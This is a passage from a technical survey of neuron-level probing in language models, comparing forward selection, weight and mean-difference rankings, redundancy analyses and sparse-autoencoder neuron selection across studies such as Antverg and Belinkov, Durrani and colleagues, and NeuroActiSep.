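Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to study how the concentration of features changes with model size. They trained probes on sets of neurons, shrinking from 256 neurons to one. In larger models, fewer neurons were enough to predict programming languages and facts about people. The concentration of features for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size, and some of the simplest text features were most concentrated in the smallest models.

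They suggest two opposing causes. Some rarer features may get their own neuron only in a large model, but a large model may also divide a broad feature among several neurons. For example, it could have one neuron for capitals in abbreviations and another for capitals in the names of constants in code, so a probe for capitals would need both. The fixed first cut complicates the comparison because it leaves a smaller share of each layer to search in the larger models, which may hide some of what small sets of neurons could achieve there.

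Two kinds of feature weren't concentrated at all. Gurnee and colleagues think the model has little need for neurons dedicated to prefixes and suffixes, because the token already carries that information.

The other was falsehood, which they tested on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false endings. They had hoped to find a neuron that responds to false endings. Small sets of neurons performed poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting a diffuse reaction to unexpected endings rather than falsehood itself. Their first cut elsewhere also left 1,024 neurons. If they applied it here too, the search had no more neurons to add, and accuracy might have kept rising with a whole layer.

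Limiting the search to one layer may have contributed to the poor result. *NeuroActiSep*, the later study of false factual statements, ranks neurons from all layers together. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, its selected neurons beat the average for randomly chosen neurons at every subset size and in every model tested. The study still treats them as a compact way to read the signal, not as the only neurons that carry it.

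### A direct test on an image generator

Baker's study does include adaptive thresholding as a separate method, though it measures something other than F1. The model is SDXL-Turbo, which generates images from text. The neurons are the 5,120 units of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. For each of 20 kinds of object, such as cats or waterfalls, the probe has to tell image patches that show the object from patches that don't.

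The main methods keep the smallest set of units whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all the units. Baker then changes the chosen units to remove the object from images or insert it into others. The removal score is the average of the share of target images in which an image classifier no longer recognises the object and the share of other images in which it still recognises what it should. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's output for the inserted object, divided by the average change for the other 19 kinds of object. Higher is better for both scores.

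Baker sets the strength of these changes in two ways, automatically with a probe or by trying several values on generated images.

| Method | Removal, automatic | Removal, tuned | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Optimal solver | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| Baker's ranking | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |

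Baker's ranking ignores overlap. It scores each unit by how much larger its share of the total activation is on the object than on other objects. Adaptive thresholding clearly beat this ranking in only one column and clearly lost to it in another, so retraining brought no consistent gain. Adaptive thresholding did at least as well as the optimal solver throughout, but the solver was again limited to 50 candidates and one minute for each size. All the results come from a single random seed.

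For 12 of the 20 objects, adaptive thresholding and the solver had the same automatic insertion score to three decimal places, which suggests that they chose the same units. Where they differed, either method could score much higher. With automatic strength, adaptive thresholding scored 0.999 for removing dogs and the solver scored 0.624, but for removing architecture, adaptive thresholding scored 0.609 and the solver scored 0.918.

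The three methods also took almost the same amount of computation, about 28 trillion operations per object. Generating the images, finding the objects in them and computing the activations probably make up nearly all of it. In a setting like this, a more careful search adds almost nothing to the total, so the choice between methods can depend on which units they find.

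## Swapping probes and rankings in multilingual BERT

A probe can score highly because its neurons were well chosen or because the probe itself is capable. In most studies, the same probe chooses the neurons and measures how good they are, so these two explanations can't be separated. Antverg and Belinkov separated them by having one probe read neurons chosen by another. They also tested whether multilingual BERT uses the chosen neurons by changing their activations and recording the words the model then predicted.

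### Seven rankings and two probes

A neuron here is one of the 768 dimensions of a word representation. The study compares three rankings of these neurons:

- The greedy ranking is the order in which forward selection adds neurons to the Gaussian probe.
- The weight ranking trains one linear probe on the whole layer and orders neurons by the average size of their weights. It adapts a method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), which gave each label an equal share of the top places even if one label depended on fewer neurons.
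- The mean-difference ranking trains no probe. If a feature has more than two labels, it adds up the differences in average activation over every pair of labels.

Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They then tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the top neurons from each of the seven lists, at every size from one to 150 neurons. The experiment covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical feature and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 features and layers 2, 7 and 12. Retraining the linear probe for every combination, list and size takes 163,800 fits.

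They didn't run forward selection with the linear probe because they believed that a full ranking would take d! retrainings, a number with 1,885 digits for 768 neurons. But d! counts every possible order of the neurons, and forward selection doesn't try them all. It ranks all d neurons in d(d + 1)/2 fits, or 295,296 for 768 neurons. Repeating this for all 156 combinations would take about 46 million fits, many of them on hundreds of neurons, which is a lot of computation but feasible. Ranking only the top 150 neurons would take 104,025 fits per combination.

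### When random neurons beat chosen ones

In almost half of the combinations, such as definiteness in layer 7 for Bulgarian, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would expect.

In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. For Hindi part of speech in layer 12, the Gaussian probe eventually did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. For Russian animacy in layer 2, the linear probe with random neurons or a reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own greedy selection. In some combinations of this kind, the Gaussian probe did worse than always guessing the most common label.

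Antverg and Belinkov also clustered the accuracy curves, and the resulting groups matched these three patterns. But they had set the number of groups to three beforehand, so the clustering doesn't show that there are exactly three patterns.

If each method had been scored only with its own probe, the Hindi result would have looked like a success for greedy selection. Antverg and Belinkov attribute much of it to memorisation, which they measure with selectivity:

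selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels

Each distinct word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can predict these labels only by memorizing individual words. If it gets 95% of the real labels right and 75% of the random ones, its selectivity is 20 points, and much of its accuracy on the real labels could come from memorizing words.

Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear probe with every ranking. It has far more parameters to fit. With 150 neurons, it estimates 11,475 means, variances and covariances for each label, while the linear probe has 150 weights and one constant per label. Memorising helps most with part of speech, because many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other function words that recur often.

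One remedy is to split the data by dictionary form, as Stańczak and colleagues did in their study of 43 languages, so that no form of a verb seen in training appears in the test set.

### The best ranking depends on the probe and the number of neurons

The table lists the three rankings from best to worst for each probe. The difference between each ranking and the next is statistically significant across the 156 combinations.

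| Neurons read | Linear probe | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | greedy, mean difference, weights | greedy, mean difference, weights |
| 50 | weights, greedy, mean difference | greedy, weights, mean difference |
| 150 | weights, mean difference, greedy | greedy, weights, mean difference |

With 10 neurons, the linear probe did worst with its own ranking and best with the ranking forward selection produced for a different probe. This is good evidence that forward selection picks informative neurons early, since the linear probe was not used to choose them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that ranking by weights worked relatively poorly for a single neuron and best for eight, though they used other models and a different penalty.

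The greedy ranking is then no longer the best, but only with the linear probe. Antverg and Belinkov summarise their results by saying that the greedy ranking is better for small sets of neurons and the weight ranking for large ones, but with the Gaussian probe, the greedy ranking was still the best of the three at 150 neurons. The best pairing of probe and ranking was the Gaussian probe with the greedy ranking at 10 and 50 neurons, and the linear probe with its own ranking at 150.

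### Greediness or the Gaussian assumption

Antverg and Belinkov offer two explanations for the decline of the greedy ranking. The first is that forward selection considers every neuron on its own but a shrinking share of the possible sets as set size grows, so it becomes more likely to miss the best set. The second is that the Gaussian assumption can make the search miss informative neurons, as with the Portuguese pair in fastText.

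The weight ranking has an advantage over forward selection because its weights come from a probe that reads all 768 neurons together, so it can give a high rank to neurons that are useful only in combination. The number of sets that forward selection skips can't fully explain the difference, because the weight ranking produces only one set of each size.

Neither of the other rankings overtook the greedy one with the Gaussian probe. If early greedy choices had badly damaged the larger sets, that probe should have performed worse on them too. This suggests that much of the decline comes from choosing neurons for one probe and reading them with another. It doesn't show that the greedy sets are close to the best possible, since the other two rankings weren't designed for a Gaussian probe.

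The Gaussian assumption fits the results better. It would make the search miss neurons that a linear probe could use, and the Gaussian probe does fail on features such as Russian animacy. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already found that such features have few or no neurons that are both informative and normally distributed.

A third cause could produce the same pattern even if every activation were normally distributed. The Gaussian probe can use differences in variance, so the greedy ranking may give some places to neurons that don't help a linear probe on their own.

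The experiment can't separate these causes, because the greedy ranking is also the only one that depends on the Gaussian probe. Separating them would require running forward selection with the linear probe, or the Gaussian probe with a less greedy search, such as one that allows swaps.

Stańczak and colleagues later made part of the missing comparison by running the same greedy search with several probes. Greediness alone therefore can't explain why the Gaussian probe did worse than others with many neurons. But they again tested each probe on the neurons selected with it, so the gap could come from poor selection, poor prediction or both.

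### How many neurons the lists share

Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share 100 × 100/768 neurons on average, or about 13, and three random lists share about 1.7. For every combination of language, feature and layer, the three rankings had more neurons in common than three random lists would. In most cases, the weight and mean-difference rankings overlapped most. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable because both of these rankings favor neurons that separate the labels, while the greedy ranking selects neurons by performance under a Gaussian assumption.

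The rankings differed more when the researchers compared languages. In layer 7, the mean-difference lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their 100 neurons. The weight ranking was less consistent, and the greedy lists for different languages shared almost no neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov suggest that this inconsistency may be a weakness of the greedy ranking. The search could be picking neurons that help the probe memorise particular words, which would differ between languages. It could also be choosing differently among neurons that carry the same information.

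Greedy search doesn't always give such inconsistent lists. When Stańczak and colleagues ran it with a linear latent-variable probe, two languages shared about 10 of their top 50 neurons for a feature, compared with about three expected by chance in a layer of 768. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was statistically significant for 40% of language pairs for number, but only 10% for case and 8% for tense. These figures come from the last layer and shorter lists, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the Gaussian probe contributes to the inconsistency.

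High overlap isn't always a good sign either. In XLM-R, another multilingual model with 768 neurons per layer, the mean-difference lists for every pair of combinations shared at least as many neurons as expected by chance, even when the features differed. Antverg and Belinkov think that some neurons in XLM-R encode several features. Another possible cause is scale. Their ranking doesn't divide a neuron's mean difference by its standard deviation, so a neuron with very large activations can rank high for many features without predicting any of them well.

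### Agreement as a measure of quality

Fan and colleagues also doubted that probe accuracy can show which ranking is best. They trained a linear classifier to recognise parts of speech from BERT neurons. It was 81% accurate with 30 random neurons and 92% accurate with 100. It reached 96% with 100 neurons chosen by mean difference, and 98% with 100 chosen by the weights of a linear probe with the squared penalty. They argue that such a test favours rankings that come from a similar classifier, and that the classifier may learn the task whichever neurons it reads.

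They therefore scored each method by how much it agreed with the others. Mean difference scored highest and the greedy Gaussian ranking lowest. In one layer of BERT, mean difference shared 66% of its top neurons with the weights of an elastic-net probe and 55% with those of a Lasso probe. The two probes shared up to 64% with each other.

Only the closest pairs of ranking methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues give that figure for ranking methods in general. The ranking from the squared penalty shared at most 29% of its top neurons with any other method.

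Agreement between methods also depends on the layer. A second score compares each method's list with a combined ranking that favours neurons near the top of the other lists. From layer 6 to layer 12 of BERT, this score fell from 0.54 to 0.39 for the elastic-net ranking, but only from 0.55 to 0.52 for mean difference. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in the last layers are highly correlated, which makes weight-based rankings less stable.

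Three of the six methods rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe and differ only in the penalty, so their votes aren't independent. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a bloc of similar methods could skew the result, and that a method which found good neurons the others missed would score badly. To test for the effect of a bloc, they compared mean difference with the elastic-net ranking, using 15 different groups of the remaining methods as voters. Mean difference scored higher with 12 of the groups, so its high score is less likely to be due to a bloc. The test doesn't address the penalty for finding good neurons that other methods miss, which matters most for the greedy ranking.

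### Changing the chosen neurons

A probe can show that a neuron carries information about tense, but not that the language model uses the neuron when it predicts a word. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses the selected neurons by changing them in the middle of the model and running the remaining layers as usual. This test doesn't involve a probe, so a capable probe can't make a poor ranking look good.

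The researchers first set the chosen neurons to zero. In most cases, they could do this to about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's error rate. With 600 to 700 neurons set to zero, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The rankings showed no clear differences, and reversed rankings sometimes did better than the originals. The input still contained the word the model had to predict, so the remaining neurons may have been enough to identify it.

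They then tried moving each chosen neuron towards its average for another label, for example from present to past:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

The multiplier α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and shrinks towards 0 down the list. A change counts as a success if the model predicts the same word with a different value of the feature. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" is a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" is not. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 neurons by mean difference succeeded for 37% of words and caused an error for 49%. Setting the top 50 to zero succeeded for none and caused an error for 1%.

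The researchers increased the number of neurons until the success rate levelled off. The table gives averages over 24 combinations, covering number and tense in English, and number, tense and gender in Spanish and French, each in three layers. The last row covers separate models for each language.

| Model | Greedy ranking | Weight ranking | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 16% with 91 neurons | 21% with 93 | 25% with 59 |
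| XLM-R | 9% with 90 | 20% with 79 | 20% with 51 |
| Single-language models | 32% with 53 | 36% with 51 | 36% with 33 |

In multilingual BERT, mean difference had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations, and the weight ranking had the highest in the other five, including all three layers for English tense. In XLM-R, mean difference did better than the weight ranking in 11 combinations, tied with it in five and did worse in eight. In the single-language models, mean difference was best outright in 13, but its average only matched the weight ranking's because it did very poorly on French tense. The most consistent advantage of mean difference is that it needs fewer neurons.

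Antverg and Belinkov conclude that mean difference tends to find neurons the model uses, although it usually did worse than the other rankings in the probing tests. They infer that it also picks neurons the model uses for other purposes, because it causes more errors of the wrong kind.

But the test favours mean difference, because it moves each neuron in proportion to the quantity this ranking sorts by. Suppose one neuron's averages for two labels differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 10, and another's differ by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both are normally distributed, a classifier reading only the first would be right 54% of the time, and one reading only the second 89%. Mean difference still ranks the first neuron higher, and the test moves it by 16. If the second neuron came first, the test would move it by only 4. For a feature with two labels, no other ranking produces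 a larger total movement with the same number of neurons. Some of the advantage may therefore come from moving the representation further, which would also explain the additional errors. A fairer test would move the representation by the same total amount for every ranking.

This bias matters less when comparing the other two rankings, since neither sorts by mean difference. The weight ranking had a higher success rate than the greedy one in 20 of the 24 combinations in multilingual BERT and in all 24 in XLM-R. The weight ranking may still benefit indirectly from the bias, because its lists overlap more with those of mean difference than the greedy ranking's do.

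A neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use, and later work treats this as a general problem. *CRANE* (2026) notes that a neuron can respond selectively to one language even though changing it doesn't specifically harm the model's performance in that language. Researchers can avoid the problem by ranking neurons by their effect on the output. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) did this and compared the top 30 neurons for different kinds of grammatical agreement in English. These lists overlapped substantially with one another, but hardly at all with the lists for common word pairs or plausible meanings.

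*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two methods of ranking neurons, using the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. The first method sets each neuron to zero and measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes. The second measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label, without changing the model. The first method takes much more computation because the language model must run again for every neuron and every example. For 768 neurons and 1,000 examples, that is 768,000 extra runs, while collecting activations for a probe takes 1,000.

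## Why different neuron sets can score alike

If one neuron scores far above the rest, every run of forward selection picks it. If dozens score almost the same, the choice depends on sampling error, as it did for the tie in the three-neuron example. With 2,000 validation examples and a probe that is 90% accurate, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so candidates that differ by a few tenths of a point are hard to tell apart.

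Near-ties between neurons occur in language models. Gurnee and colleagues scored the 50 best single neurons in a layer for compound words such as "social security". Usually one to five neurons stood out, but all 50 had a high F1. Suppose a search has five places to fill and ten interchangeable candidates for each. Then 100,000 sets have about the same score, and two runs that pick among them at random have 0.5 neurons in common on average.

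### Clustering correlated neurons

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured how much neurons overlap in two language models, BERT and XLNet. Each has 13 layers of 768 neurons, or 9,984 in total, counting the embedding layer that first turns tokens into vectors. A neuron here is one dimension of a word representation. Their first measurement doesn't use labels to choose neurons:

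1. Record every neuron's activations on the same text, and compute the correlation between each pair of neurons.
2. Define the distance between two neurons as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation.
3. Merge neurons into clusters, as long as the average distance between the merged groups stays below a threshold.
4. Keep one random neuron from each cluster, and train a probe on those.

With a threshold of 0.7, the BERT probes kept an average of 1,488 neurons. Their average accuracy over 11 tasks was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% when using all the neurons, so Dalvi and colleagues call 85% of BERT's neurons redundant. They report 92% for XLNet, but that average covers only the four tasks that label individual words, and BERT also reaches 92% on those tasks. Over all 11 tasks, their counts give 85% for XLNet, the same as for BERT.

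Neurons can count as redundant here without being duplicates. A threshold of 0.7 lets groups merge when their average correlation is only 0.3, and a neuron with that correlation accounts for 9% of another's variance. Many of the discarded neurons therefore have no single replacement, and the probe has to combine others to make up for them. A stricter threshold of 0.3, which requires an average correlation of 0.7, still discards about 74% of BERT's neurons on the word-labelling tasks. About 95% of these tighter clusters contain neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones.

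Dalvi and colleagues then ranked all 9,984 neurons for each task by their weights in an elastic-net probe, and kept the fewest top-ranked neurons that preserved at least 97% of the full probe's accuracy. For BERT, the most they needed was 750, for dividing sentences into phrases, so they say that a given task can do without at least 92% of the neurons. The fewest they needed was ten, for recognising duplicate questions in a copy of BERT fine-tuned on that task. The neurons they count as redundant include irrelevant ones as well as ones that repeat useful information. Only the second group gives a search alternative sets to choose from, so a high percentage of redundant neurons doesn't by itself imply strong path dependence.

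### Minimal sets that aren't the smallest

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used much the same procedure:

1. Train an elastic-net probe on all the neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons once by the size of their weights, drawing on the top neurons for every label.
3. Retrain the probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on.
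4. Stop when the accuracy comes within a chosen tolerance of the full probe's.

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* that 5% of the neurons were enough to predict parts of speech. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) report the same share in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* and say they considered stepwise selection infeasible with so many neurons. Forward selection of 499 neurons out of 9,984 would take about 4.9 million fits. Ranking the neurons and retraining five probes takes six fits, plus about 200 to tune the penalty.

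The table gives the number of BERT neurons in these "minimal" sets. The first two columns come from the 2020 study by Durrani and colleagues, and the last from Dalvi and colleagues.

| Feature | Within 0.5 points of the full probe | Within 2 points | At least 97% of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 250 | 290 |
| Semantic category of a word | 400 | 250 | 330 |
| Position in a phrase | 1,000 | 600 | 750 |
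| Syntactic role in the sentence | 1,500 | 698 | 330 |

A "minimal" set is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons, taken from one ranking, that meets the tolerance. Changing the tolerance alone can change its size a lot, but other details of the set-up matter too. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues needed 499 neurons for parts of speech even though they allowed a loss of a full point, while 400 had met the stricter tolerance in 2020.

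Even at a fixed tolerance, there can be a smaller set than the one the procedure finds. The ranking may include neurons that nearly duplicate each other, and the procedure never drops a neuron that has become unnecessary. It also adds about 100 neurons at a time, so it can add more than it needs.

Dalvi and colleagues found smaller sets when they changed their method. In the new method, they chose how many layers to use, clustered the neurons in those layers, and ranked only the neurons that remained. For deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the original method selected 40 BERT neurons and the new one selected ten, both with 89.1% accuracy. For recognising paraphrases, accuracy was 85.0% with the 190 neurons from the original method and 86.3% with the 100 from the new one. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look for only one minimal set per task, because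 trying every combination is intractable.

### How well the other neurons do

In 2023, Durrani and colleagues also retrained probes on random neurons and on the lowest-ranked ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy for BERT, with 499 neurons for the first two features and 999 for the third.

| Neurons read | Part of speech | Semantic category | Position in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 | 96.2% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
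| Top-ranked | 95.9% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Random | 94.1% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Lowest-ranked | 93.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% |

They conclude that the network contains many sets of neurons that carry the same information. The scores are close, but the random set for parts of speech makes 44% more errors than the top-ranked one, and none of the random or lowest-ranked sets would meet the one-point tolerance. Much of the accuracy is also easy to reach. In tests by Dalvi and colleagues, BERT's embedding layer, which hasn't yet combined a word with its context, was enough for 89.6% on parts of speech. The results are good evidence that many sets are nearly equivalent, but not that they are fully interchangeable.

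A neuron that looks useless in one probe can be useful in a retrained one. When Durrani and colleagues kept the full probe's weights and set all but a random 20% of the neurons to zero, accuracy on parts of speech fell to 28%. But a probe retrained on a random 5% of the neurons reached 94%.

Redundancy also depends on the model and how it was trained. In 2021, Durrani and colleagues trained models further on a single task (fine-tuning) and then probed them for parts of speech again. After BERT had learned to decide whether a sentence answers a question, its lowest-ranked 5% of neurons still gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 94.9% before. In XLNet, the same training cut the accuracy from 91.2% to 10.3%, while accuracy with the top-ranked neurons fell only from 96.5% to 94.7%. A bad choice of neurons would therefore be much easier to detect from the score in the fine-tuned XLNet than in BERT.

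### Random neurons in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters

*NeuroActiSep* makes a similar comparison in three more recent models: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A neuron here is a unit just after the nonlinearity. The probe reads activations on the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, and predicts whether the answer will be false. The study ranks neurons with a variant of mean difference that accounts for how strongly each neuron's output feeds into the rest of the model.

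The study chose neurons using CounterFact, then trained and tested probes on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It tried seven set sizes, doubling from 4 to 256 neurons. The table shows at which sizes the selected neurons beat the average of random sets from the same layers.

| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | all sizes | 4 to 64 |
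| Llama | all sizes | 4 to 128, by a small margin |
| Qwen | all sizes | none |

The advantage on TriviaQA was largest for the smallest sets. Sixteen selected neurons beat a linear probe on the model's entire last-layer vector, and performance peaked at 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for the other two models. The TruthfulQA results are noisier because that dataset has only 817 questions, while the TriviaQA test used 10,000.

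With thousands of neurons, selection no longer helped. The next table gives the AUC on CounterFact itself for sets of about 4,000 neurons, with the random sets drawn from all layers.

| Neurons read | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked but with varied activations | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

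Random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models. One likely reason is that the ranking ignores overlap between neurons. Most of the selected neurons came from later layers, and the study suggests that many of those carry overlapping information, while the random sets were spread more widely across layers.

The last two rows show that not every large set scores well. A random set probably does well because it includes enough informative neurons. The lowest-ranked neurons may also seem less informative than they are, because the linear probes read activations that the experimenters hadn't put on a common scale. A penalised probe has trouble using a neuron whose activations barely vary.

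Even where selection clearly beats random draws, a huge number of other sets may score as well as the selected one. Mistral has about 459,000 of these neurons, which form about 1.8 sextillion sets of four. If only one set in a thousand matched the selected one, that would still leave 1.8 quintillion alternatives. Comparing the selected set with an average of random draws, here or on Pythia, can show that selection is worthwhile, but not that the chosen neurons are special.

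### Deleting a selected neuron from the model

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the Pythia models rely on individual neurons that their probes had selected. They deleted single neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive, and then had the model classify people, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The deletions had very little effect on the answers.

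They offer two explanations. The model may have already computed the fact in an earlier layer, with the selected neuron responding to the result. Or other neurons may supply the same information and make up for the loss of this neuron. In either case, the fact is available elsewhere in the network, so a probe could predict it without this neuron.

Deleting the neuron together with its likely substitutes would help distinguish the explanations. If the neurons can substitute for one another, the model's answers should get worse once all of them are deleted. If they only respond to a fact that the model has already computed and can use through another path, deleting them all should still change little.

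Single neurons sometimes matter. Zeroing one neuron that responds to French text raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, doing the same to a comparable neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

### Telling substitution from search failure

When two runs return different neurons for the same feature, the second set may be a good substitute for the first, or one of the searches may have missed a better set. A first step in telling these apart is to compare held-out scores. For example, two five-neuron probes might classify the same 2,000 test examples, the first with 91.0% accuracy and the second with 90.6%. Only the first is right on 64 examples, and only the second is right on 56. The difference of 0.4 points then has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 1.5. This is compatible with substitution if the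 experimenter regards a difference of 1.5 points as negligible. If the whole interval lay above that margin, the second search would have missed a better set.

The next step is to count the neurons that the two sets share and measure the correlation between those that differ. Two neurons that both predict past tense will correlate across the whole dataset because both respond to tense, so it is more informative to calculate the correlation separately for past-tense and other verbs. If it stays high within each group, the neurons are near copies. If it drops to near zero, they carry the feature with independent noise, so either might replace the other, but a probe would do better with both.

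One neuron may also substitute for several others combined, which pairwise correlations can miss. A regression that predicts each neuron found in only one set from all the neurons in the other can detect this.

Two neurons can be correlated without being interchangeable, so correlation can't replace comparing the scores of the sets. In the first version of the three-neuron example, B and C have a correlation of 0.58, but replacing B with C in the set {A, B} lowers R² from 1 to 0.75.

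The experimenter can also remove the first set from the layer and search again. If the new set scores about as well on test data, the layer contains at least two separate sets that the probe can use. If it scores clearly better, the first search missed a better set that was available to it. The random and lowest-ranked sets in the 2023 study by Durrani and colleagues are a weak version of this check, since nobody searched for the best of the remaining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons that are redundant on its dataset, and that listing them all requires repeated pruning.

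However, removing the whole set at once can hide a failure. In the three-neuron example, forward selection returns C and A. Removing both leaves only B, which scores 0.5, so the original pair looks hard to replace. Removing only C leaves A and B, which score 1 and reveal the mistake. Repeating the search with each selected neuron removed in turn is therefore worthwhile, though each repeat takes about as many fits as the original search.

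A substitute that works on one dataset may fail on another if it relies on a side effect of the feature, like the muscle genes in the colon cancer data. Testing both sets on text from a different source can reveal this problem. An experimenter who wants to change the model's behaviour also has to intervene on each set.

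## Forward selection against exhaustive search in sparse autoencoders

Measuring how far a quick search falls short of the best set of neurons requires scoring every set. This is impossible in a layer of 768 neurons, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two-dimensional data can be small enough to allow it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared quick methods, including forward selection, with exhaustive search on SAEs of up to 32 neurons. (This is Chenhao Zhang, not the author of the forward-backward algorithm.) They also compared quick methods on photographs and restaurant reviews, where exhaustive search is infeasible.

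### Why probes read SAE neurons

Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one per feature. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate these features.

A neuron here is one unit of the mostly zero vector that an SAE's encoder computes from the activations, which is longer than the activation vector itself. In a ReLU SAE, a neuron is active whenever its weighted sum of the activations is positive. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest sums for each input, so whether a neuron is active also depends on the other neurons' sums.

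If each SAE neuron stood for one feature, a probe would need very few of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected this to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. But across 113 classification tasks, adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary probing methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs have an advantage when the probe may read only a few neurons. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that every SAE they tested clearly beat the 0.65 scored by the same number of coordinates from the model's activation vector.

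### When every chosen neuron must be active

An ordinary probe adds up weighted activations, but Zhang and colleagues predict that an input has the feature only if all the chosen neurons are active on it. The inputs predicted to have the feature are therefore the intersection of the sets of inputs on which each neuron is active, so a set of neurons can be scored by counting inputs, without fitting a probe.

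Adding a neuron to an intersection can only remove inputs, so recall never rises, though precision may. An intersection also has no negative weights, so one neuron can't cancel noise in another the way neuron 3 did for the Gaussian probe.

Neurons that cover separate parts of a feature can detect all of it through a weighted sum, but not through their intersection. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one neuron for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". If the first covered 70% of the tokens that start with the letter, the second covered the other 30%, and neither fired on any other tokens, the first alone would have an F1 of 0.82. A weighted sum of the two would reach 1, but their intersection would be empty and score 0.

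Intersections make forward selection easier when every candidate neuron is active on all the examples with the feature. The task is then to exclude as many of the other examples as possible. Adding neurons has diminishing returns, so forward selection excludes at least 63% as many examples as the best set of the same size. This guarantee does not apply to F1 if neurons miss some examples with the feature, because adding a neuron can then lower the score.

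Ranking neurons by their individual F1 has no such guarantee, because it can select near-copies. For example, a dataset might have 100 examples with the feature and 250 without it. Neurons A and B are both wrongly active on the same 100 examples without the feature, and C is wrongly active on the other 150. The table gives the F1 if the neurons are active on every example with the feature, and if each independently misses 10% of them.

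| Neurons that must be active | F1, no misses | F1, each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The ranking puts A and B ahead of C. With no misses, selecting by rank reaches the same F1 as forward selection but uses three neurons instead of two. With misses, the extra neuron also lowers the final score.

### Scoring every set in a small SAE

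Zhang and colleagues used synthetic data in which each feature is a cluster of 10,000 points in the plane. One dataset has eight separate clusters and the other has 12 that partly overlap. With 32 neurons there are about 4.3 billion possible sets, while forward selection scores at most 528 to grow the set from one neuron to all 32. They also compared matching pursuit, which picks neurons by what the current set leaves unexplained, and ranking neurons by individual F1.

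The ranking's best F1 was only slightly different from that of exhaustive search, but the ranking needed more neurons to reach it, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues call the ranking near-optimal. They also plot results for forward selection and matching pursuit, but don't discuss how close those came to the optimum. Their written discussion therefore supports the simple ranking more directly than it does forward selection.

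Some features in these data do need several neurons. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a straight line, so it takes several lines to separate a cluster surrounded by others. For one such cluster, F1 rose from 0.405 with one ReLU neuron to 0.887 with seven. In a Top-K SAE, it rose from 0.441 with one neuron to 0.958 with three.

However, it is hard to choose badly in a small SAE. The SAEs in that example had 16 neurons, so two random sets of seven share about three neurons on average. With 16,384 neurons, they would share 0.003. A ranking that comes close to the optimum in the two-dimensional example could miss it by much more in a language model.

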